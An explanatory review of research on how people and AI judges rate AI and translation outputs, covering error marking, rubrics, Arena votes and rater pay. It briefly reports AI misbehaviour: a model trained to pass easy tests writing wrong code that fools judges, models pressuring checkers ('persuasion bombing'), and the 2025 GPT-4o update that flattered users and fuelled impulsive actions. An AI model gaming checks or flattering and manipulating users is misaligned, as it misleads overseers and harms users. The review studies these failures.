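Even an independent check can fail if the model has learned to pass it. In a pilot study, programmers wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests for each program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a judge wrote, though the model had never seen those tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. If a judge had picked three of those at random, the program would have had about a 2% chance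 of passing them all. The judges' tests were too easy, and they would have learned more from a few difficult inputs than from a dozen simple ones.

Asking the AI to defend its answer is riskier, because the reply comes from the same source as the error. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard uses the term "persuasion bombing" for cases in which professionals try to validate a model's output and the model pushes back and tries to persuade them. The judge then has more to read but not necessarily more evidence. Even outside research can raise confidence in a wrong answer, as it did for the freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers online.

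AI judges have a similar weakness. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had them check answers to 500 factual questions, and only 23% of the answers were right. A weak judge, Qwen3-8B, accepted 50% of the wrong answers when it saw the answer alone and 86% when it also saw the reasoning behind it. With the reasoning, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, accepted fewer of the wrong answers (8%, down from 29%) but rejected more of the right ones (44%, up from 9%). Its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) fell from about 1.9 to 1.6, and its accuracy rose only because most of the answers were wrong. Style also mattered, since nearly all the judges rejected more answers when the researchers interrupted the reasoning with true but irrelevant facts. Judges benefited more from doing their own reasoning. In *Explicit Reasoning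 Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that small models were about 10 points more accurate when they reasoned before giving a verdict, and that padding out the worse answer swayed them less.

Human judges could likewise form their own view before reading the AI's argument. Several people who screened proposals for MIT Solve asked for this in interviews afterwards, although it would have taken them more time and effort.

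## Experiments comparing rating procedures

A developer can change how judges rate without changing the judges. Machine translation has the longest record of such changes. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs an annual competition in which people rate many systems' translations of the same texts, and researchers can have those translations rated again using a different procedure. Translations rarely have an answer key, so most of these experiments measure how well raters agree or whether two procedures rank the systems alike, and only a few measure how often the raters are right.

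### Overall scores and marked errors

In the 2020 competition, people gave each passage an overall score from 0 to 100. For *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators mark every error in many of the same translations. In this procedure, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the rater highlights the faulty words, chooses a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and labels the error as major or minor. The penalty is usually 5 points for a major error and 1 point for a minor one.

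Suppose the original means "The clinic closes at six on Friday" and the translation reads "The clinic opens at six on friday". The wrong verb, a major error, adds 5 points and the missing capital, a minor one, adds 1, for a total of 6, where 0 is perfect. A translation with the right verb but four clumsy phrases would score 4 and count as better. If a major error added only 3 points, the two translations would tie. Freitag and colleagues tried several weights and chose 5 because it gave a stable ranking that still separated the systems. They did not test whether readers mind a major error five times as much as a minor one.

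The researchers included translations written by people among the machine translations. The table shows where those human translations ranked, with 1 as the best.

| Raters and procedure | Three human translations into German, out of 10 | Two human translations from Chinese, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original competition, score from 0 to 100 | 1, 4, 10 | Last of 9 (only one included) |
| Crowd workers, score from 0 to 6 | 1, 2, 5 | 2, 7 |
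| Professionals, score from 0 to 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Professionals, marked errors | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |

The first and last rows differ in both raters and format, so comparing them can't show which mattered. The middle rows help separate the two effects. Crowd workers and professionals using the same scale ranked the translation systems differently. Two separate groups of professionals produced almost the same ranking even though they used different formats, and for German they disagreed only about the order of one neighboring pair of systems. Expertise therefore seems to explain most of the change in the rankings, although the professionals also rated each passage three times and the crowd workers only once.

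The format mattered more for individual passages. The professionals' overall scores and error totals for the same passages had a rank correlation of only about 0.5, and the gap between human and machine translations was wider when they marked errors. A developer may not need marked errors to find the best of ten systems, but might need them to train a model on the score of each passage.

These results show how closely the other methods agreed with the errors professionals marked, which Freitag and colleagues used as the standard. The closest thing to a known correct answer is the assumption that professional translators were still better than machines in 2020. *Attaining the Unattainable* (2018) had also found that professionals agreed with each other more than non-experts did and saw a wider gap between human and machine translations.

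### Marking errors without naming them

Marking errors in full is slow, and people willing to do it are hard to find. In *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025), only two of 24 recruits finished the task. The same person sometimes marked an expression as an error in one translation and accepted it in another.

Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, tested a simpler procedure. Raters mark major and minor errors without choosing categories, then score the passage from 0 to 100 with the marks still in view. This took a typical rater 34 seconds per passage, compared with 49 seconds for full MQM. Both procedures ranked about 95% of pairs of systems in the same order as an earlier, more thorough set of MQM ratings.

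The researchers also ran a rare test of accuracy. They replaced a few words in some translations with random ones, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense", and had the same raters judge both the original and altered versions.

| | Error span annotation | Full MQM |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged version received the worse score | 86% | 78% |
| Rater marked the damaged words | 56% | 76% |

Raters failed to score the damaged version lower in 14% to 22% of cases, even though the damage was this crude. People using the simpler procedure often noticed that something was wrong and lowered the score without marking the words responsible. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because the MQM raters were professionals experienced in that procedure, while the others were translators or bilingual speakers.

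Differences between groups of raters can be much larger than differences between procedures. The professionals whom Kocmi and colleagues hired marked 0.53 errors per passage using MQM, whereas the earlier group had marked 3.37 using the same procedure on the same translations.

Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, found a similar gap in English-to-Russian translations from the 2024 competition. They had in-house evaluators repeat the competition's error span annotation and had 13 professional translators use a more detailed procedure with ten main error categories and five levels of severity.

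| | Typical time per passage | Errors marked per passage | Major errors per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition raters | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| In-house evaluators, same procedure | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 1.68 |
| Professional translators, detailed procedure | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 1.74 |

The in-house evaluators took over four times as long as the competition raters and marked five times as many errors. The professionals took two and a half times as long as the in-house evaluators but marked hardly any additional major errors. Extra care seems to have helped mainly in the first two minutes or so, but the groups differed in both skill and time, so it is unclear how much each contributed. There was also no answer key, so some of the additional errors could be false alarms.

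### Comparing translations and checking them again

Raters may find a translation easier to judge when they can see another one next to it. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same professionals rate translations in three ways. They marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two side by side, and chose the better of two. Raters agreed least when they saw one translation at a time and most when they marked errors side by side. The gain was particularly large for English to German, where agreement rose from 0.23 to 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

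Raters also marked errors more consistently when they saw both translations together. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, raters marked it consistently 67% of the time if they saw the translations together and 27% of the time if they saw them separately. Choosing the better translation cost about a third less than marking errors, and raters agreed slightly more than when they marked errors one translation at a time. This is encouraging for the quick comparisons developers use to train models, but the finding is about agreement, not accuracy.

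*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) extended error span annotation to several translations at once. Three at a time worked best. Raters took 54 seconds per passage instead of 78, and two raters' scores for the same translation differed by 17 points on average instead of 20. But raters also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per passage instead of 1.9. They may have stopped marking things that were not really errors, or they may have missed more real ones. The experiment could not show which, because it did not include errors known in advance.

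Checking whether raters prefer human translations to machine ones is no longer a substitute for testing them on known errors. In the same experiment, raters gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a higher average score than a professional human translation, however many translations they saw at once. When a procedure ranks a machine translation above a human one, the raters may be wrong or right.

The WMT competition has nevertheless adopted the new format. Professionals used error span annotation for most language pairs in 2025 (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*), and WMT (2026) planned to collect its human ratings with the side-by-side version. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the resulting data contain more than 560,000 marked errors, each labeled as major or minor but not assigned a category.

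Another option is to have someone check the errors that raters have marked. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professionals revised a finished set of marked errors. Raters who revised their own work deleted about 10% of their marks but added 30% to 41% more, so the main benefit was finding errors they had missed. Separate groups of raters also agreed more after revising. For English to German, they ranked pairs of translations the same way 66% of the time, up from 57%.

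To test whether raters would simply accept existing error marks, the researchers added false ones to words that three earlier raters had considered correct. Raters left 13% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 25% in English-to-German translations, and one rater left 79%. A second look can find more errors, but a few raters will accept most of the marks they are shown.

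The first set of marks can also come from an AI. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) used AI marks to cut the time per marked error from 71 seconds to 31, and reported little sign that raters trusted the AI too much. In the experiment by Riley and colleagues, AI marks reduced rating time by only 2% to 12%, perhaps because the AI missed so many errors that raters still had to read everything carefully.

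### Building a rubric for AI answers

Marking errors works less well when the problem is something the answer leaves out, such as a warning to see a doctor. A rubric can cover such omissions. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, or about ten per conversation (*EvidenceAgentBench*, 2026). Each criterion is worth positive or negative points, and the score is the points earned divided by the positive points available.

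For a question about chest pain, a rubric might give 10 points for advising urgent care and 5 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and subtract 8 for recommending exercise. An answer that advises urgent care but also recommends exercise would earn 2 of the 15 available points, or 13%. An answer that only advises urgent care would earn 67%.

The points let a developer decide in advance which faults matter most. *WHBench* (2026) is a women's health test with 23 criteria. Passing one safety criterion earns 6 points and failing it loses 5, while failing one formatting criterion loses only 1, so good formatting can't make up for dangerous advice.

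Experts may choose different criteria. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), people independently wrote rubrics for the same business cases. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and two people's rubrics typically differed in length by 3.6 criteria. Only 47% of pairs of human scores were within ten percentage points of each other.

A written criterion can also leave the hard part of the judgment to the rater. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that an answer "does not overstate certainty", where the rater must still decide how much certainty is too much. It cites earlier education research showing that vague criteria can lead raters to interpret the same rubric differently or fall back on their overall impression. A rater who falls back on an overall impression might then score each criterion to match it.

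### Do rubrics make human judges more accurate?

The clearest evidence on accuracy is a small experiment by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *RubricBench*. They collected 1,147 pairs of AI answers, choosing many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. For each request, experts wrote a rubric, a short list of yes-or-no criteria, without seeing the answers. Two experienced raters then judged 100 pairs using either the experts' rubrics or rubrics written by Google's Gemini.

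| Judge | With expert-written rubrics | With AI-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 92% correct | 61% correct |
| Gemini | 83% correct | 54% correct |

Rubric quality changed the accuracy of both kinds of judge by about 30 percentage points. With a poor rubric, people did only moderately better than guessing. Although the experiment had only two human raters, it is strong evidence against giving raters AI-written criteria that no expert has checked. However, a judgment counted as correct if it matched an earlier human preference, so part of the 92% could reflect a shared view of what a good answer looks like.

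The experiment did not include people judging without a rubric, so it can't show whether the experts' criteria helped the human judges, who might have scored 92% anyway. AI judges without a rubric usually scored between 40% and 47% on the full set of pairs, but people may be less easily misled by length and layout.

In one of the failures, a user had asked for a detailed, fetishistic description of a real celebrity's body. The experts' rubric included a criterion for whether the answer refused. The AI-written rubric had a criterion for whether the answer included all the details the user wanted, but none for whether it should have provided them. Someone following the AI-written rubric would prefer an answer that complied to one that refused.

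The same thing could happen with ordinary factual errors. If a rubric covers ten features of a medical answer but not the dose, an answer with a lethal dose can get full marks. A rater giving an overall score can at least take the dose into account. A developer could let raters flag serious faults that the rubric doesn't cover, but this would help only if raters knew enough to recognise them.

Expert-written rubrics also cost much more. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, calls their cost severe, but it describes evidence that an AI inflates scores when it grades answers with its own rubric.

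Other studies have compared rubrics with overall ratings but did not measure how accurate human judges were. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, used existing human ratings of school essays and AI answers to test how well AI raters agreed with people. Examples and extra context tended to improve agreement, while more complex criteria tended to reduce it. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric made AI judges agree more with each other but not with people, so higher agreement among judges is poor evidence that a new rubric works.

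Judges could break down the answer instead of the idea of quality. *DxHF* (2025) describes an interface that splits two long answers into short lists of claims, which raters can compare without remembering everything they read. The interface raised the accuracy of feedback by 4.7%. But the study measured accuracy against the most popular choice for each pair of answers, so the raters came closer to other people's preferences and not necessarily to the truth.

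No one appears to have published the most relevant comparison, in which the same people judge AI answers already known to be right or wrong, once with a rubric and once with a single overall score.

### Adding up the scores

After a rater scores an answer on several criteria, either the rater combines the scores into an overall impression or a formula adds them up. Psychologists have studied this choice since 1954, when Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl reviewed studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of fixed formulas and found that the formulas usually did as well or better.

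*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) later combined 136 studies of health and behavior. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average than clinical judgment. They were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clearly worse in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two methods were about equally good. The studies could measure accuracy because the researchers could compare each prediction with what happened.

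*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel et al., 2013) found a larger difference in hiring. Predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with later job performance when experts combined the information about applicants by judgment, and 0.44 when a formula combined it. By the conversion used for the lens model, these correlations correspond to picking the better of two applicants 59% and 65% of the time. Experts can still contribute, since their own ratings can be part of the information the formula combines.

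Translation ratings seem to show the opposite. Kocmi and colleagues calculated a score for each passage from the errors that raters had marked. These scores agreed less well with the earlier ratings than the raters' own overall scores did, which they gave after marking the errors. One reason is that a mistake can affect several words, so a rater may mark it twice and the formula will count it twice.

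The planted errors suggest another reason. Raters using error span annotation marked only 56% of the damaged words, but gave the damaged version the worse score 86% of the time. They had noticed more than they marked, and a formula can use only the marks. Formulas should therefore work best when raters record everything important. Otherwise, the overall score may contain information that the formula's total lacks. Collecting both would let a developer check the answers where they disagree.

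A formula can also limit the damage from irrelevant information. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*, asked students to predict other students' grades. Their predictions were less accurate when they had interviewed the person than when they had only background information such as previous grades. Some interviewees were secretly answering at random, and the interviewers formed impressions of them just as confidently as of those giving real answers.

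The interview seems to have distracted them from the one fact that predicted grades well. This resembles the lie-detection studies in which extra cues weakened the influence of the best one. It also fits the lens model's prediction that irrelevant cues do more harm than slightly wrong weights.

In a structured interview, the employer asks every applicant the same job-related questions and scores the answers on a fixed scale. A 2022 review by Sackett and colleagues estimated that structured interviews had a correlation of 0.42 with job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. A judge questioning AI models could likewise write one set of questions for all of them before reading any answers. That would make the models easier to compare, but the hiring research can't show whether it would help judges spot false claims.

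### Answering first, waiting and giving reasons

Cognitive forcing functions are procedures meant to make people think before they accept an AI's recommended answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists and a "diagnostic time-out" before a doctor settles on a diagnosis.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested three ways of presenting an AI's recommendations to people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some people had to give their own answer before seeing the recommendation, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, the three procedures led people to accept fewer wrong recommendations than simply showing the recommendation with an explanation.

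People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The measures also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. That could limit their value for paid raters, who may just look at something else during a forced wait. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which reviews this research, warns that too much disruption can also make people perform worse.

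The main result combines three different measures, so it is weak evidence for delay in particular. Waiting gives people time but no new information, and compulsory thinking time did not help the students choosing between cars or apartments. Answering first gives the judge a definite task and produces a verdict that the AI hasn't influenced.

But answering first can also make people more stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with help from an AI. Those who recorded their findings before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. This looks more like a change in response bias than an improvement in sensitivity. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recording their findings first did not lengthen the task.

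The benefit of answering before seeing the AI's answer therefore depends on whether the judge or the model is more often right. A specialist checking a weak model has good reason to answer first, but a non-expert who writes down a guess and then defends it against a much better model will lose accuracy. The first answer should also not be rushed, because people who judged headlines under time pressure gave worse answers when they later had time to think.

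Developers can also require raters to give reasons for their ratings. The jam and story experiments suggest that explaining a judgment in one's own words can make the judgment worse, but pointing to evidence may have a different effect. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, asked online workers to copy the part of a web page that supported their rating of its relevance to a search. Across about 10,000 judgments, this made the ratings more reliable and, once workers were used to the task, took almost no extra time.

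Raters who must copy a passage have to find something specific in the text that another person can check, whereas they can write a reason such as "clear and well argued" without pointing to anything. Marking errors in translations may help for the same reason. Freitag and colleagues think that having to point to an error stopped professionals from penalising free translations that were correct. However, a passage is better for showing relevance than truth, since a rater can copy a confident sentence that is false. No one appears to have tested whether requiring quotations helps people judge the correctness of AI answers.

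### Several quick ratings instead of one slow one

A developer could also spend the same money on more judges. Allen and colleagues (2021) tested this with news in *Scaling up Fact-Checking Using the Wisdom of Crowds*. Three professional fact-checkers researched 207 articles, and 1,128 ordinary Americans rated them after reading only the headline and first sentence or so. The average rating from a small group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

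This is close to a test of accuracy, because the fact-checkers had gathered evidence the crowd had not seen. It also shows that quick judgments can contain useful information even when each one is unreliable. But the fact-checkers often disagreed, so matching their level of agreement is not a very high standard. False news headlines may also look less plausible than false answers from a good language model.

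In the translation study by Freitag and colleagues, crowd workers rated one of the human translations into German below two machine translations. Its author had deliberately rephrased the text, and Freitag and colleagues think the crowd workers preferred literal translations because they were easier to check. Each system's score was an average over more than a thousand passages, which should have removed most of the random variation. Adding more crowd workers with the same preference would not have corrected the mistake.

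The figures from Popov and colleagues give a rough upper limit on how well averaging could find errors. A professional spent 6.3 minutes on a passage, enough time for eleven competition raters to spend 34 seconds each. One such rater marked about 14% as many errors as a professional. If every mark was correct, every error was equally easy to find, and the raters missed errors independently, the eleven together would find about 81% of the errors the professional found.

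The real share would probably be much lower. Eleven quick readers tend to notice the same misspelled name and miss the same subtle change of meaning, especially if none of them knows the subject. Someone would also have to combine their marks, because an average score would hide an error that only one reader had found.

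## Records from working rating systems and surveys of raters

Arena, the website where the public votes on pairs of AI answers, relies on many casual judges instead of a few careful ones. It reported in June 2026 that it had more than 10 million monthly users and had collected over 82 million votes. Random mistakes largely cancel out across that many votes, which makes them useful for finding influences that voters share. They are much less useful for testing whether more thought would improve the votes, because nobody chose at random which voters would think for longer.

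### Votes on Arena

On the site known until January 2026 as LMArena, and before that as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed AI models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. It ranks them using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength score and uses the difference between two scores to predict how often one will beat the other.

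In 2024 LMSYS, the research group that started the site, added measures of style to this calculation. In simple form, the regression in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) is

chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

s = strength of A − strength of B + 0.249 × length + 0.031 × lists + 0.024 × headings + 0.019 × bold text

Each style term is the difference between the two answers divided by their total, then rescaled so that the terms are comparable. A 20-token difference in length therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. If the rescaling uses standard deviations, as is usual, a model whose answer is longer by one standard deviation beats an equally strong model about 56% of the time.

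Length mattered far more than formatting. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because answers with lists tend to be longer. The table shows how the corrections changed the ranks of five of the 20 models listed (tied models share a rank).

| | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
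| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The top model kept its place, as did two of the three that had tied for second, but some lower-ranked models moved a long way. Without a correction, length could affect the top ranks more today because the leading models' scores are so close. In a 2026 Arena list of the best-value models, the top four scored 1506, 1505, 1500 and 1493. The 13-point gap between first and fourth means that the first would beat the fourth about 52% of the time. The most recent published estimate, from 2025, is that an answer one standard deviation longer gains about 41 points.

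The correction may also remove too much. LMSYS describes its analysis as observational and notes that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. A model that explains its steps would lose credit for something voters were right to value. Only an experiment that changed the length of answers without changing their content could separate the effect of length from that of quality.

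Tone raises the same problem. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published in April 2025, used an AI to classify the tone of answers. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But after LMArena corrected for length, formatting and the strength of the models, the coefficients for tone were tiny (0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral, compared with 0.238 for length), so most of the raw advantage probably came from something other than positive tone. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones slightly more often than not. LMArena's example of a very negative answer correctly calls a question about transporting Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge nonsense.

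Developers can exploit whatever voters like. In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 in LMArena's rankings. LMArena called it a "customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It was among the models that dropped in rank when LMArena corrected for style and tone.

Some influences on votes have nothing to do with the answers. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. These voters favored the model on the left and models made by the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias. The preference for the left-hand answer is fairly clear evidence of careless voting, but the preference for the same company's models could reflect the real advantage of continuing a conversation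 in a familiar style. Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary.

### Votes and factual accuracy

Style corrections can't show whether voters reward false answers. In July 2026 Arena addressed this more directly by having AI search agents check over 2 million claims from answers that people had voted on. About 87% of the claims in ordinary text conversations were true, and answers contained five claims on average. If errors occurred at random, about half of five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster, which would lower that share, but voters must still see false claims often.

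Models that won more votes were only slightly more factual, and Arena describes the two measures as largely unrelated. Most of the top models lost points as Arena gave factual accuracy more weight. That drop alone doesn't show that voters were misled, because models at the top of one ranking usually fall when a second, weakly related measure is added.

Voters also have good reasons to choose a less factual answer. Arena compares the average truthfulness of each answer's claims, so an answer with one true claim scores higher than one with nine true claims and one false one. A reader who wanted a full explanation might sensibly prefer the second. A model can also get a perfect factual score by making no checkable claims.

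Arena compared models' average scores, not individual votes. A better test of the judges would use pairs in which one answer was clearly more accurate, and measure how often people chose it and whether voters who spent longer reading did so more often. Arena currently offers a ranking that gives factual accuracy a weight of 25%, but users have to switch it on, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026).

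### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. About 500 million people were then using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

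Most of the evidence before the launch favored the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that its standard tests generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. It also used such clicks as an extra reward in training, and believes this probably made the flattery worse.

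OpenAI's expert testers, experienced model designers who spend a lot of time talking to each new model before its release, were less happy. Some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy either. The company had to choose between these impressions and the positive results, and it launched the update, which it now calls the wrong decision.

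The experienced testers, who had talked to the model at length, were closer to the truth than the users, who had clicked a button. The testers resemble the neonatal nurses described by Kahneman and Klein, who sensed an infection before they could explain how. Like the nurses, they had practice, since they had seen many earlier models. But the users' clicks were also quick judgments without stated reasons, and those favored the flattering model, so the case doesn't compare intuition with deliberation.

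One case also can't show how reliable the testers are. Suppose a company makes 40 updates, four of which turn out badly, and its testers were uneasy before three of those four. If they were also uneasy before 27 of the 36 good updates, their unease was equally common before good and bad updates, so it didn't help predict which would turn out badly. If they were uneasy before only six of the good ones, an update that made them uneasy had a 33% chance of turning out badly, compared with 10% for all updates. OpenAI has not published a record of how often its testers were uneasy before good and bad updates. This case attracted attention because the launch failed, and few people would have remembered some testers' doubts if it had gone well.

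OpenAI's decision was also harder than it looks in hindsight. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, estimates that a company checks hundreds of signals before a release. With that many, a few will look bad even for a good model, so a company can't cancel a launch whenever one does.

OpenAI has since said that it will block launches based on testers' impressions, even when user trials look good, and that it is adding tests for sycophancy. These tests give testers something specific to look for, but the next problem may be one that nobody has identified yet.

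### Three researchers and four chatbots

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) is a close study of a few judges. Three members of the research team, the evaluators, rated answers from four chatbots without knowing which chatbot had written them. Two others, the analysts, rated the same answers and then studied the evaluators' scores and comments. The team simplified the rating form over three rounds, partly because the evaluators found the early versions demanding.

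| Round | Requests | Rating form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 about real events | Named criteria, each scored from 1 to 5 with an explanation |
| 2 | 7 about everyday problems | Questions without the names of the criteria, scored with an explanation |
| 3 | 6 designed to mislead the chatbots | Yes-or-no reports of errors, with a description |

The evaluators often confused the criteria. For example, they mixed up relevance with consistency, and a comment about correctness might really be about how much detail the answer gave. Oliveira and colleagues think the evaluators formed an overall impression and used it to fill in the separate scores, a known risk of rubrics.

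Evaluators were required to explain their scores, but their scoring was still inconsistent. In the first round, they sometimes gave a good score with a critical comment, or a score with no explanation. One evaluator complained that an answer was too brief to be justified, although the analysts considered it clear and complete. When a chatbot failed to provide a proper train timetable, one evaluator gave the lowest score for relevance, another gave the middle score, and the third gave the highest score without comment.

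Across the rounds, evaluators tended to reward dense answers and long lists of references, whether or not the references were credible. One question in the last round was about changes to a UNESCO charter that does not exist. Gemini's answer contained both a correct statement that there was no such charter and a list of changes to it, and none of the three evaluators objected.

These observations are useful examples but weak evidence about causes. The study had only three evaluators, and the analysts who identified their mistakes belonged to the same team. Oliveira and colleagues also report that evaluators relied more on surface features as the tasks became denser. But both the requests and the form changed in every round, and the rounds took place in different months. The study therefore can't show whether the simpler forms made the evaluators better or worse, or whether tiredness had any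 effect. It shows that academics could miss errors even when they knew the study's purpose and had been asked to look for them.

### Time and pay in annotation work

Researchers who hire people to rate AI outputs sometimes publish how long the work took, and the times vary widely. Three students made 3,600 judgments each for *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) in about six hours, or one every six seconds. Each received a $75 gift card, or about $12.50 an hour and two cents a judgment. Their judgments agreed closely. The task seems to have been to see whether a short answer matched a known correct one. Six seconds may be enough for that, but it is not enough to check whether a claim is true.

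Marking errors takes longer. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), online workers averaged 129 seconds per text, at a cost of about 50 cents each, or roughly $14 an hour. The AI model o3-mini did the same work for about a third of a cent per text.

Pay can work against an instruction to think carefully. If a rater earns a fixed 50 cents per text, finishing in 65 seconds instead of 129 doubles the hourly rate to about $28. But workers don't always hurry. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), online workers answered seven or nine questions about each of a series of quotations. They took 35 minutes on average, longer than the 20 to 30 the researchers had recommended. A few people who left the task open while doing something else could have raised that average.

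The closest published data on time and quality come from *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024). The researchers and their hired annotators took about two and a half minutes per evaluation. Two people's scores were within one point of each other in 84% of cases and more than two points apart in 8%. The large disagreements often involved either very short times, with the same score for several answers, or times of more than 1,000 seconds. The researchers suspected carelessness or lost concentration in both cases.

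If they are right, recorded time is a poor measure of deliberation when it is very short or very long. A rater who takes 17 minutes may have been away from the task for 15 of them. Hard items also tend to take longer and produce more errors, as they did in the medical studies. These data measure agreement, so they can't show whether the raters who took an ordinary amount of time were right. A developer could find out by recording how long raters spend on answers already known to be right or wrong, but there seems to be no published study of this kind for AI-written text.

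### Why people trust slow thinkers

Organisations might still ask raters to deliberate because they assume careful thinkers are better thinkers. De Neys and Raoelison (2025), in *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, looked for this assumption in 11 studies with about 3,000 people in total and two with versions of ChatGPT. Participants read short descriptions of people who solve complex reasoning problems. One person "reflects deeply" and spends a lot of time and effort, while another follows their intuition and spends little of either. Some descriptions added that the person's answers were usually right or usually wrong. Participants then rated, from 0 to 10, how good each person was at reasoning, how smart the person was, and how far they would follow the person's advice.

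*Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones* (Dolan, 2025) reports that accuracy had a large effect on the ratings, but participants still preferred the deliberate thinker when both people were equally accurate, even when both scored 95%. The preference was stronger when participants had no information about accuracy. It also appeared in France and India, and when the description said the intuitive person did not "need" much time, which sounds efficient rather than lazy. The two versions of ChatGPT gave similar ratings.

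In one study, participants could win £1 by betting on someone to solve a new problem, and they were far more likely to bet on the deliberate thinker. Their bets may not reflect a strong preference. If two people are equally likely to succeed, betting on either gives the same chance of winning, so even a slight preference can decide the choice.

Participants kept the preference when they had only about six seconds to read and rate a description while remembering a pattern of crosses. The belief that deliberation is better therefore seems to be an intuition itself. Even people who usually rely on intuition may share it, judging by the title of a conference poster, Raoelison and De Neys (2026), *Even Intuitive Thinkers Prefer Deliberative Thinkers*.

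Preferring the deliberate thinker may be reasonable. Someone who works through a problem may explain the answer better, and may handle unfamiliar problems better than someone whose intuition comes from practice with familiar ones. De Neys also stresses that the studies measured what people believe about good thinking, not which kind of thinking is more accurate.

The belief could explain why a developer might add a compulsory justification or a minimum time to a rating task without first testing whether it helps. Written reasons look like evidence of careful work, so they may make a manager trust the verdict more, whether or not it is right. This explanation is still a guess, because the studies didn't survey anyone who designs rating tasks, and their participants judged descriptions of strangers.
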